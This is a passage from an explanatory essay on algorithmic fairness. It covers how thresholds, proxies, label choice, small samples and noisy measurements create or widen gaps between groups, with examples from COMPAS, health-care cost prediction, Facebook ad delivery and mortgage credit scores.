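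Amplification can also depend on settings that people choose after training. The 2025 paper *How I Met Your Bias* studies diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Models trained on digits whose colours were associated with their shapes produced images with a weaker association than the training data when they used few steps, and a stronger one when they used many. The same trend appeared with photographs of faces. The trained model was the same each time, so the data and training cannot explain the change.

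### The COMPAS data and a model trained on them

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used disparate impact ratios to compare the gap between groups in 60,789 real COMPAS records with the gap in a model's predictions. They divided the COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, into low and high risk, then trained a logistic regression, a standard model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

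| | Ratio for Black people | Ratio for Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Predictions of the logistic regression | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The figures imply that Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the records, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. (The exact ratios of others' rate to Black people's are 0.4821 and 0.3755, though the article sometimes gives the second as 0.37.) Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute 20.58% of the model's bias to the model itself, but that figure is the increase relative to the bias in the records. The increase makes up about 17% of the total bias in the predictions.

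They attribute the increase to a biased outcome variable. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but the available data record who was arrested, and police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. A model trained to predict arrest as accurately as possible will therefore treat traits associated with being Black as signs of risk.

This could explain why the records contain a gap, but it poorly explains why the gap grew. Both rows of the table used the same label, which was the COMPAS score, not rearrest. Any unfairness in that label was already present in the ratio of 0.48, so something else must explain the fall to 0.38.

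Thresholding is a plausible explanation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of Black people and 19.3% of others are high risk in the records, a ratio of 0.48. Under Leino and colleagues' formula, with a distance of 1.8 between high-risk and low-risk cases, the model would rate 37.8% of Black people and 14.1% of others as high risk, a ratio of 0.37. It would miss high-risk people in both groups, but proportionally more in the group where they were rarer. The close match is partly luck, since the true rates and distance may be different, but it shows that thresholding alone can produce a change of this size.

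Comparing the groups' average predicted probabilities before rounding would test this. If race is one of the features, a logistic regression with no penalty on its weights gives each group an average predicted probability exactly equal to its recorded rate in the training data. The ratio of average probabilities would then still be 0.48, and the whole change would come from the cut-off. If race is not a feature, the averages could differ from the recorded rates, and the choice of features could account for some of the increase.

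Biased labels can widen gaps between groups and distort how those gaps are measured. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examines models that outline structures in medical images. Even with balanced age groups, training on labels of unequal quality increased the disparity between younger and older patients, and the disparate impact ratio fell to 0.79. Measuring the disparity against such labels overstated it by 40%.

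Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a similar result for US mortgages, where a model trained on lenders' past decisions increased racial bias in approvals by over 13%. Bias in those decisions would again explain the original gap better than it would explain the increase.

### Simpler and smaller models

People often prefer simple models because they are easier to understand and check. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simple models harm disadvantaged groups. In their model, an applicant's true merit depends only on their features, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that indicate high merit. A simple rule ignores some features and gives all applicants with the same remaining features their average score.

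Their illustration is a college that stops reading admissions essays. The numbers here are invented. The college has 90 places and 200 applicants with the same grades, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Sixty of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged applicants have strong essays. Applicants with strong essays would score 80 in their courses, and the others would score 50.

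| Admission rule | Advantaged group admitted | Disadvantaged group admitted | Average course score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 45 | 45 | 63.5 |
| Ignore essays but use group membership | 90 | 0 | 68 |
| Read everyone's essays | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| First admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then draw lots | 35 | 55 | 67 |

Without essays, the college has a new reason to discriminate. The average applicant would score 68 in the advantaged group and 59 in the disadvantaged group, so a college that wanted only the best results would admit nobody from the disadvantaged group. If the college considered essays, it would learn nothing more from group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every simplification of this kind that ignores group membership creates such an incentive.

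They also proved that for any simple rule, some more complex rule does better on both merit and the disadvantaged group's share of places. This claim is narrower than the title suggests. Reading everyone's essays improves results but reduces the disadvantaged group's places from 45 to 30. The rule in the last row improves both, but it gives the disadvantaged group special treatment, which the law may not allow. The proof also applies only to simplifications that fix some features and ignore the rest, as short decision trees do.

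Some evidence of the incentive in hiring comes from a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite. The experiment was on "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. A likely reason is that employers who could no longer see individual records relied more on race.

Compression makes a model smaller, but not necessarily easier to understand. A developer might remove a network's least important connections so that it can run on a phone. Suresh and Guttag noted that compact models tend to lose rare patterns. A group with many rare cases could therefore do much worse even if the average error hardly changed. Hall and colleagues' results with small networks suggest that a model with little capacity may also depend more on easily detected signs of group membership. However,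 they trained those networks at that size, and compressing a large network after training could have different effects.

### Remedies and their costs

If the cut-off causes the gap, the lender can keep the model and change how it uses the scores. The table compares four ways of deciding in the loan example at the start of this section. A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

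| Decision rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 50% | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 60% |
| Cut-off at 57% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 57.5% |
| Cut-off at 65% | 50% | 0% | 50 points | 52.5% |
| Approve at random, with a probability equal to the score | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10 points | 52.8% |

Moving the cut-off to 57% removes the gap with a modest loss of accuracy, but moving it a little further brings the gap back. The lender would have to check each possible cut-off on its own data, and check again if its applicants changed. Moving the cut-off can still be very effective. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's image experiments, it reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, a better result than Zhao and colleagues' specialised correction achieved. That comparison used Zhao and colleagues' older measure, which has the faults described earlier.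 A lender could also set a different cut-off for each group, but this would usually be disparate treatment.

Randomising reproduces the original 10-point gap exactly with any calibrated scores. But the lender would refuse 30% of the applicants who scored 70% and approve 45% of those who scored 45%, and two people with identical records could get different answers. A lottery limited to people near the cut-off would reduce accuracy less but might leave more of the gap.

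Another option is to keep the probabilities instead of rounding them. A lender might charge interest according to risk, so that a small difference in scores led to a small difference in interest rates. A judge could see that a defendant's risk was 52% instead of just the words "high risk". But the judge still has to decide whether to detain the defendant, and applying a private cut-off of 50% would bring the gap back.

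Plecko and Bareinboim think the law should specify how much of this widening is acceptable. US law lets an employer defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is a business necessity. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish a weak version of this defence, which would allow only differences that exist in the true outcome, from a strong version, which would also allow differences added by rounding. If differences in repayment were a legitimate reason for differences in lending, the weak version would permit 10 points of the lender's gap but not the 40 points added by rounding.

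Reducing gaps that come from training requires changing the model. Leino and colleagues removed weak features, keeping only those with the most influence towards each class. They chose how many to keep so that accuracy on the training data did not fall. On a prostate cancer dataset, the original model predicted positive for nearly everyone and was right 52.7% of the time. Removing weak features cut the excess of positive predictions from 47.3 points to 10.0 and raised accuracy to 90.2%. For a network that judged whether faces were attractive, the excess fell from 7.7 points to 0.2 with almost no change in accuracy. The method did little for a colon cancer dataset, where the excess stayed above 22 points. On one text dataset, accuracy fell from 89% to 88%.

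Hall and colleagues recommend that developers consider amplification when choosing a model's size, penalties and training time, as they already do with accuracy. Reducing amplification can conflict slightly with improving accuracy. In the paper's experiments, the weight decay that gave the least amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy. Developers also need to know which group each person belongs to to measure amplification, and many avoid collecting that information.

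## Proxies for group membership and proxies for the goal

A model's decisions may depend on people's race or sex even if the developer never collects that information. An address can indicate race, and a first name usually indicates sex, so features like these are proxies for group membership. The label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict, can also be a proxy for the developer's goal. For example, a hospital that wants to find the patients who most need care may train its model to predict medical bills because bills are easy to look up. Both kinds of proxy can pass on an old disparity or create a new one, but developers remedy the first by changing the features and the second by changing the label.

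### How a model recovers group membership

Leaving out the protected attribute to try to make a model fair is called "fairness through unawareness". In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how well the remaining features predict that attribute by training a second model on them and calculating its AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 50%. It was 69% for race in the COMPAS data, 93% for sex in a standard income dataset and 99.8% for sex in a collection of chest X-rays.

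The decision model can learn to penalize a group without a separate step to work out who belongs to it. Training increases the weight of any feature that helps match the labels. If loan officers marked women down, traits that are more common among women will correlate with low marks, and the model will count those traits against applicants. Each trait may be a weak clue, but dozens together can identify most women.

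Ceccon and colleagues showed that unfair labels can do more harm when the data contain strong proxies for group membership. In the income data, they relabelled some of the high-earning women as low earners, trained a model and tested it against the original labels. With 20% of these women relabelled, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates rose from 8 points to 21, and with all of them relabelled it reached 55. In the COMPAS data, where the proxies for race are weak, even relabelling everyone left the gap about where it started. The model couldn't distinguish the group with false labels, so its predictions became harsher for both groups. Removing the features most closely correlated with sex from the income data also reduced the effect of the false labels.

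Written documents are especially likely to reveal group membership. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. It converted the essays, CVs, transcripts and references into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. A simple model could predict an applicant's sex from these numbers with an AUC of 99.6%. The AUC was still 81.3% after names, pronouns and other obvious signs were replaced with neutral wording.

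They then made the admissions scores unfair by adding points to men's scores and subtracting the same number from women's. To measure the effect, they compared a model's predictions for male and female versions of the same application. Their theory implied that the model would reproduce about 91% of the gap they had added, and the results broadly agreed. When they changed scores by 2.5 points each way on a scale from 4 to 20, admitting the top fifth of applicants meant admitting almost no women.

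### New bias from accurate labels

In those experiments the proxies passed on a disparity already in the labels. A proxy can also create a disparity when the same feature means different things in different groups. Suppose a lender has accurate records of 100 people in each of two groups, and 20 people in each group defaulted. The only feature is the length of a person's credit history. In group A, most people start borrowing young, so a short history is unusual and often a sign of trouble. Many people in group B arrived in the country recently, and for them a short history does not predict whether they will repay.

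| Credit history | Defaults in group A | Defaults in group B | Model's score for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Long | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 120 (13%) |

Group membership isn't an input to the model, so it gives everyone with a short history the average risk of 30%. That is half the real risk in group A and one and a half times the real risk in group B. If the lender refuses everyone who scores at least 25%, it refuses 20% of group A and 60% of group B. It refuses 10% of the people in group A who would have repaid, and 60% of those in group B. The labels contain no gap or mistake, so this is a new bias.

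If the model used group membership, the lender would refuse only members of group A with short histories. Wrong decisions would fall from 72 to 36, but the lender would treat two people with the same short history differently because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

This is the omitted-variable problem that Fu and colleagues described, with group membership as the missing variable. It also explains the gap between the two groups of artificial college applicants that Haider and colleagues studied, where test scores were informative in only one group. The gap became much larger when places were scarce. In one test, three quarters of each group were qualified, but the college could admit only a tenth of all applicants. It took those with the highest predicted chances, who were mostly people whose features made their qualifications obvious. As a result, it admitted 18.1% of the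 privileged group and 1.9% of the other.

The admissions researchers found signs of a similar bias in real applications. Before they altered any scores, their model rated the female version of an application 0.64 points (±0.56) higher, on average, than the male version, so the true difference could be tiny. The admissions officers showed no significant preference for either sex once the researchers adjusted for 396 detailed criteria. Plausibly, the embeddings missed something that the officers valued and that was more common among women, perhaps part of their academic record, so the model used signs of being female as a proxy for it.

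For a linear model, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* gives this bias exactly:

bias = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + …

Here s is the average change in a feature when the application changes from female to male, and α is the feature's weight. Suppose officers give credit for public service, women do more of it, and no feature records it. A feature that reflects feminine wording might then get a weight of 2 points. If the male version of an application scores 0.3 lower on that feature, its predicted score is 0.6 points lower, although the applicant's achievements are the same.

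An experimental hiring tool at Amazon marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", a failure usually blamed on biased hiring records. The researchers use the same reasoning to raise another possibility, that a model could have learned this penalty from fair records if its features left out something relevant to the job that was correlated with sex.

### What happens when a developer removes a proxy

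Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a misleading feature can make predictions worse, even when the feature adds nothing to what the other features already contain. This happens when there are too few records to determine every weight in the model.

Their argument uses a very small example, restated here for lending. Suppose creditworthiness is exactly 2 × income + 2 × savings, and the training data contain one person, who has an income of 1, no savings and therefore a creditworthiness of 2. Many sets of weights fit this record, and training tends to pick the set with the smallest sum of squares. With income and savings as the only features, it gives income a weight of 2 and savings a weight of 0, because the only person in the data had no savings.

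If we now add a redundant feature equal to income + 2 × savings, which is 1 for this person, training can fit the record with a weight of 1 on income and 1 on the new feature. This lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. Because the new feature includes savings twice, the model happens to give savings the correct effective weight. Deleting the feature would make predictions worse for everyone with savings. If the feature had been income − 2 × savings, the model would have given savings a negative effective weight, and deleting the feature would have improved predictions.

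Whether removing a misleading feature helps therefore depends on how a group differs from the people in the training data. Khani and Liang prove that removal may not help even when the dataset is balanced, meaning that the feature and the label are unrelated. They also tested the idea on celebrity photographs. The model predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, and they removed the feature that recorded whether the person was wearing earrings.

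| People in the photographs | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removal cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 62 points to 26, but it reduced accuracy for the two groups that make up about two thirds of the photographs. A model that detects toxic comments had similar results. Removing words such as "gay" made it 19 points more accurate on harmless comments that contained that word and 40 points less accurate on toxic ones.

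Removing one proxy can also make a model rely more on those that remain. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour but kept earrings, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Their models were trained on only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples. In a related experiment with handwritten digits, the effect of removing a feature shrank as the training data grew, so the effect should be smaller for a lender with millions of records.

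### Health costs in place of health needs

A bad proxy for the goal can do harm even if the features are excellent and the predictions accurate. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. This one used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

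The study used the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program was close to calibrated as a predictor of cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

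The two results are compatible because the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, mistrust of doctors and doctors' attitudes all contribute to this gap. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To estimate the effect on places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the percentage of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available when a model made its prediction. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained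 new models on the same records with different labels. The table shows the patients whom each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

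Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have shown how much the label affected that share. Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while 18.3% would have been if the health system had drawn patients at random from each band of scores.

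The program's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Whether the bias was "in the data" depends on what the data were supposed to measure. The cost records were accurate and became a faulty measure only when someone used them to represent need. The same records also contained the diagnoses the researchers used to build a better label. Unequal spending was an injustice that predated the program, but choosing cost as the target turned it into unequal access to extra care. Still, a defender of "bias in, bias out" can point out that Obermeyer and colleagues describe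 the remedy as changing the data, since labels are part of the training data.

There were sensible reasons to choose cost: the care programme existed partly to save money, costs are easy to measure, and a review by the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used programs by how well they predicted cost. The four-fifths rule would not have detected the problem. Black patients were about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so their selection rate was higher than White patients', though still too low given how ill they were.

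### Advertising to the cheapest audience

A program's objective can also be a proxy for the goal even when nobody has made a mistake about the label. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for information about careers in science and technology. They asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and about 2.0 million times to women, and the gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 44.

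Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167% of the time compared with 0.131%, which is evidence against the explanation that Facebook's program had learned from clicks that women were less interested. Women were also more active on Facebook, so the gap was not due to a lack of opportunities to reach them. If the program had learned local prejudices, the gap might have varied with a country's wealth, girls' schooling or the share of women in work, but it did not depend significantly on any of these.

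Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that fewer women saw the ad because it costs more to advertise to women. Each time someone loads a page, Facebook runs an auction among advertisers who want to reach that person. Suppose a careers website will pay up to $5 for 1,000 views, whether the viewers are men or women. Other advertisers will pay $4 for men, $4 for half of the women, and $6 for the other half, who often buy what they see advertised. The website wins every auction for men but only half of those for women, so if there are as many women as men, two thirds of its audience is male. The gap comes from what other advertisers will pay to reach women, not from the website's targeting or from who clicks on the ad.

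On average, Facebook suggested higher prices to advertisers for reaching women, which fits this account. The careers advertisement cost 12 cents per click for both sexes, probably because it won only the auctions it could afford. The evidence is indirect, however, because Lambrecht and Tucker could not see rival bids. They add that publishing the program's code would not have helped a regulator, who would have found only instructions to keep costs down. Tucker told Scientific American (*Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*) that the same problem would affect advertisements for housing, insurance or shoes.

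In most other tests, women and girls also received fewer views than men and boys. Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019), in *STEM and teens*, ran a social-media campaign for each of 101 high schools, and girls received 24 fewer views than boys on average. Lambrecht and Tucker report that men also received more views on the three other platforms they tried. Press figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) include an exception on Twitter, where women received 66,000 views and men 52,000, although each view by a woman cost about 17% more. A higher price doesn't have to mean fewer views if an advertiser spends enough.

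Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by running the same Facebook advertisement for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached on the smallest budgets and under 45% on the largest. This is stronger evidence than the original field test because only the budget changed.

They also found that the content of an advertisement had a separate effect on who saw it. With identical targeting, the audience was 90% male for their advertisements for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs. To find out whether users' reactions caused such gaps, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a white square. Facebook still delivered them to different audiences, so it was probably estimating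 automatically who would find each picture relevant before anyone had reacted. Unlike the effect of price, this effect may well be inherited from past data, since platforms base such estimates on how people responded to earlier advertisements.

Facebook first restricted advertisers' choices. Ali and colleagues report that it settled several lawsuits by no longer letting advertisers target housing, job or credit advertisements by age, sex or ZIP code. That prevents deliberate exclusion but doesn't affect the auction or the estimates of relevance. Rules against targeting can also stop advertisers from correcting an imbalance. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to reach equal numbers of men and women by running a separate campaign for each, but Facebook rejected the campaigns because job advertisements aimed at one sex break federal law. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's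 owner, Meta, agreed to also change how it delivers advertisements, starting with housing, so that the mix of sexes and estimated races among the people who see an advertisement is closer to the mix among those eligible to see it.

### Removing proxies, keeping them or using the protected attribute

Meta's approach requires estimating people's race in order to treat races more equally, which is the opposite of fairness through unawareness. Researchers disagree about whether developers should remove proxies, keep them or use the protected attribute openly, and much of their disagreement is about how far to trust the labels.

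The case for removing proxies is strongest when labels are unfair and better ones are unavailable, because the unfairness then reaches the decisions through the proxies. The admissions study supports this. One of its models used only the 396 criteria that officers considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience, and a language model graded each application on each criterion. These grades predicted sex poorly, with an AUC of 61.7%. When the labels favoured men, adding the embeddings to the criteria made predictions of the unfair scores more accurate and predictions of the original scores less accurate. The model that used only the criteria selected the most gender-balanced classes, which also had the highest original scores.

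That success arose partly because the officers who gave the original scores used much the same criteria. Choosing relevant features also can't correct labels that overvalue one of them. When the researchers simulated scores that favoured graduates in economics, business and engineering, the quality of the admitted class fell as the favouritism grew.

People who would keep proxies argue that most of them also carry real information. In the lending example, a short credit history is a real warning sign in group A, even though it also indicates membership of group B. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, researchers removed a model's slight preference for women by averaging its predictions for the male and female versions of each application. But that preference seems to have stood in for real merit that the embeddings missed, so the corrected model admitted too few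 women and a weaker class. Removing all information about sex causes a related problem, because it pushes the model towards equal selection rates even if one group is better qualified. A fairness constraint can have a similar effect if the model meets it by penalising traits associated with a group.

Using the protected attribute openly is most attractive when the labels are reliable and a feature means different things in different groups. It halved the number of wrong decisions in the lending example, and in medicine it can improve predictions of risk. It also lets a developer see and control the attribute's influence, which would otherwise enter unnoticed through proxies. The main objections are that it is often illegal and that, if the labels are unfair to a group, the model can identify that group's members without error and treat them unfairly too.

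Khani and Liang tested a compromise that uses a sensitive feature in training but not in decisions. They trained one model with the feature, used it to label 50,000 new photographs, and trained a second model on those labels without the feature. In the lipstick experiment, the second model was right 83.2% of the time, almost as often as the first model, and its accuracy for people wearing only earrings was 58.7% instead of 33.3%. The method helped little with toxic comments, partly because some of the human labels were themselves biased. None of these choices about features would have fixed the health program, which already excluded race and needed a different target.

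## Small samples, missing records and faulty measurements

A lender that uses sensible features and the right label can still create a gap between groups if it has few records of one group, or if that group's records contain more errors. Even random errors that don't disadvantage the group on average are enough, because a cut-off turns small differences in an estimate into different decisions.

### Too few records

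Suppose 10% of borrowers default in each of two groups, and a lender refuses any group whose estimated default rate is above 12%. (Refusing whole groups is crude and often illegal, but a model does something similar when it scores people by postcode or occupation.) The lender has 10,000 records of one group and 100 of the other. A random sample of 100 has a 20% chance of containing 13 or more defaults, which would lead the lender to wrongly refuse the small group. The lender would wrongly refuse the large group only if its sample contained more than 1,200 defaults instead of the expected 1,000, which almost never happens.

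The typical error in an estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of records. That is 3 percentage points for the small group and 0.3 for the large one. Both estimates are right on average, but only the small group's is often wrong by enough to fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

With a cut-off below 10%, the same error favours the small group. If the lender refuses any group with a default rate above 8%, it should refuse both. It almost always refuses the large group, but the small group has a 32% chance of recording eight or fewer defaults and getting its loans.

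| Records of the group | Chance of refusal with a 12% cut-off | Chance of approval with an 8% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Whether this bias is new depends on the baseline. If the default rate is 13% in the small group's sample and 10% in the large group's, the records already contain a gap of 3 percentage points, which the lender has amplified. The bias is new relative to the true default rates, which are equal.

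A common remedy is to pull estimates from small samples towards the overall average. The lender might add 400 imaginary borrowers with a 10% default rate to the small group's 100 real ones. With the 12% cut-off, it would refuse the group only if at least 21 of the real borrowers had defaulted, which happens less than one time in a thousand if the group's true default rate is 10%. But if the true rate were 20%, the lender would approve the group 56% of the time, compared with 3% before. The remedy replaces a random error with a consistent one, which helps small groups that are riskier than average and harms those that are safer.

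### What more data can fix

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts to show when collecting more data would help. Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible prediction from the available features. Bias, here in a purely statistical sense, is the error added when the model's typical prediction differs from that best one. Variance is the error added because a model trained on one particular sample differs from the typical model. The gap in error between groups 0 and 1 is then:

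gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Here is an invented example for a lender's model.

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Difference | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% | 12% | 2 points | Features that are more informative about group B |
| Bias | 1% | 2% | 1 point | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 1% | 6% | 5 points | More records of group B |
| Total | 12% | 20% | 8 points | |

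The lender can remove at most 5 of the 8 points by collecting more records of group B. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors for them only with new information or extra bias or variance. A developer who requires equal errors without changing the features may therefore have to make predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict.

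Developers can't observe the three parts directly, but they can train the model on samples of increasing size and plot the error. Chen and colleagues found that the curve usually fits the formula α × n^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of records, the first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that remains. They tested this on a model that predicted from US census data who earned over $50,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited records, that gap would level off at about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates at about 8. In a model trained on most of the data, the gaps were 6.0 and 7.8 points, so more records of the same kind would have done little to reduce the gap in false positive rates.

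The next step is to find the people for whom the model has too little information. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case dividing "manager" into more specific jobs could help.

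The smallest group does not always get the worst predictions. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 70.8% for white patients. For book reviews, the error was 0.36 for female authors and 0.22 for male authors, and the researchers estimated that more reviews of books by the less common sex could eliminate the gap. The extra records have to come from the population that the model will serve, because adding data from a different population makes an estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

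### Noisy measurements

More records don't help if the information about each person is unreliable. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of two groups. A selector sees only a signal, such as a test score, which equals true quality plus random error. The error has a variance of 0.25 in the first group and 1 in the second.

A selector who knows this should give less weight to the noisier signal. A person's expected quality is the signal divided by (1 + the error variance), so it is 0.8 times the signal in the first group and 0.5 times in the second. To reach an expected quality of 1, someone in the first group needs a signal of 1.25, and someone in the second needs 2.

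| Rule | Selected from the group with the accurate signal | Selected from the group with the noisy signal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected quality above 1 | 13% | 8% |
| Expected quality above −1 | 87% | 92% |
| Unadjusted signal above 1 | 19% | 24% |

Discounting pulls everyone in the noisy group towards the average, so fewer of them look excellent or terrible. A strict cut-off therefore selects fewer of them, and a lenient one selects more. In each group, 16% of people have a true quality above 1, but the strict rule selects about 64% of these people in the first group and 33% in the second.

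In the third row, the selector ignores the difference in noise and applies one cut-off to the raw signal. Random errors push more people in the noisy group above the cut-off, so this group gains, although those selected from it have lower average quality (0.92, against 1.29 in the other group). Whether noise favours or harms a group therefore depends on the cut-off and on whether and how the selector adjusts for the noise.

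In US mortgage lending, noise in credit scores seems to harm the groups whose scores are less reliable. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) linked the credit files of 50 million people to property and demographic records, and found that a widely used credit score predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Its AUC was 7% to 9% lower for these groups than for other applicants.

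To compare applicants fairly, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the rejected ones were. They checked whether rejected applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. They also used the dates on which regulators examine banks' lending to their local communities. Banks lend more just before these examinations, so the extra borrowers show how risky it is to lend to people who would normally just miss approval. Blattner and Nelson used this information in a model of lenders' decisions and estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants.

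The difference in accuracy came mostly from the data. Training a separate model for each group, or giving one group's records more weight, hardly changed the difference. Minority and low-income applicants more often had "thin files", with few loans or few years of history. These and other differences in the files, such as past defaults and the variety of accounts, explained about half of the difference in accuracy. Refusing people credit also keeps their files thin, so the problem can continue.

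In a simulation that made the scores equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people it would have been efficient to lend to before the change. The simulation assumed that lenders know how reliable each group's scores are and discount them accordingly, and it left out interest rates. If some lenders apply the same cut-off to everyone's raw score, as in the third row of the table, more precise scores might help minority applicants less.

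### Missing people and false labels

Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of leaving some or all of a disadvantaged group out of the training data. In seven datasets, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the group from the records used to build a model. For comparison, they kept the group but mislabelled some of its positive cases, as in the earlier experiment on women's incomes. They tested every model on unaltered data and repeated each experiment ten times.

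The table gives the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model recognised a larger share of the positive cases in the advantaged group. The results come from logistic regression, except those for the two image datasets, which come from neural networks.

| Prediction (disadvantaged group) | Unaltered data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of its positives mislabelled | 80% of its positives mislabelled |
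|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
| High income (unmarried people) | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 62 |
| Not reoffending, COMPAS data (Black people) | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Low violent crime in an area (ethnic minorities) | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 62 |
| Employment (ethnic minorities) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Good credit risk (people aged 25 or under) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
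| Disease in chest X-rays (women) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Tumours in skin photographs (people with the darkest skin) | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 |

Removing 80% of the group made no clear difference in any of the datasets. Removing all of it significantly widened the gap in two cases, women's incomes and women's chest X-rays, and narrowed it for unmarried people. Mislabelling did far more damage in most of the datasets.

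Chen and colleagues used the same income data and found that sample size did matter, but they shrank the whole dataset, while Ceccon and colleagues removed only one group and left the model plenty of other people to learn from. If education and occupation predict income in much the same way for men and women, the model can learn most of what it needs to predict women's incomes from men's records. This wouldn't work in the earlier lending example, where a short credit history was a warning sign in one group and meant nothing in the other.

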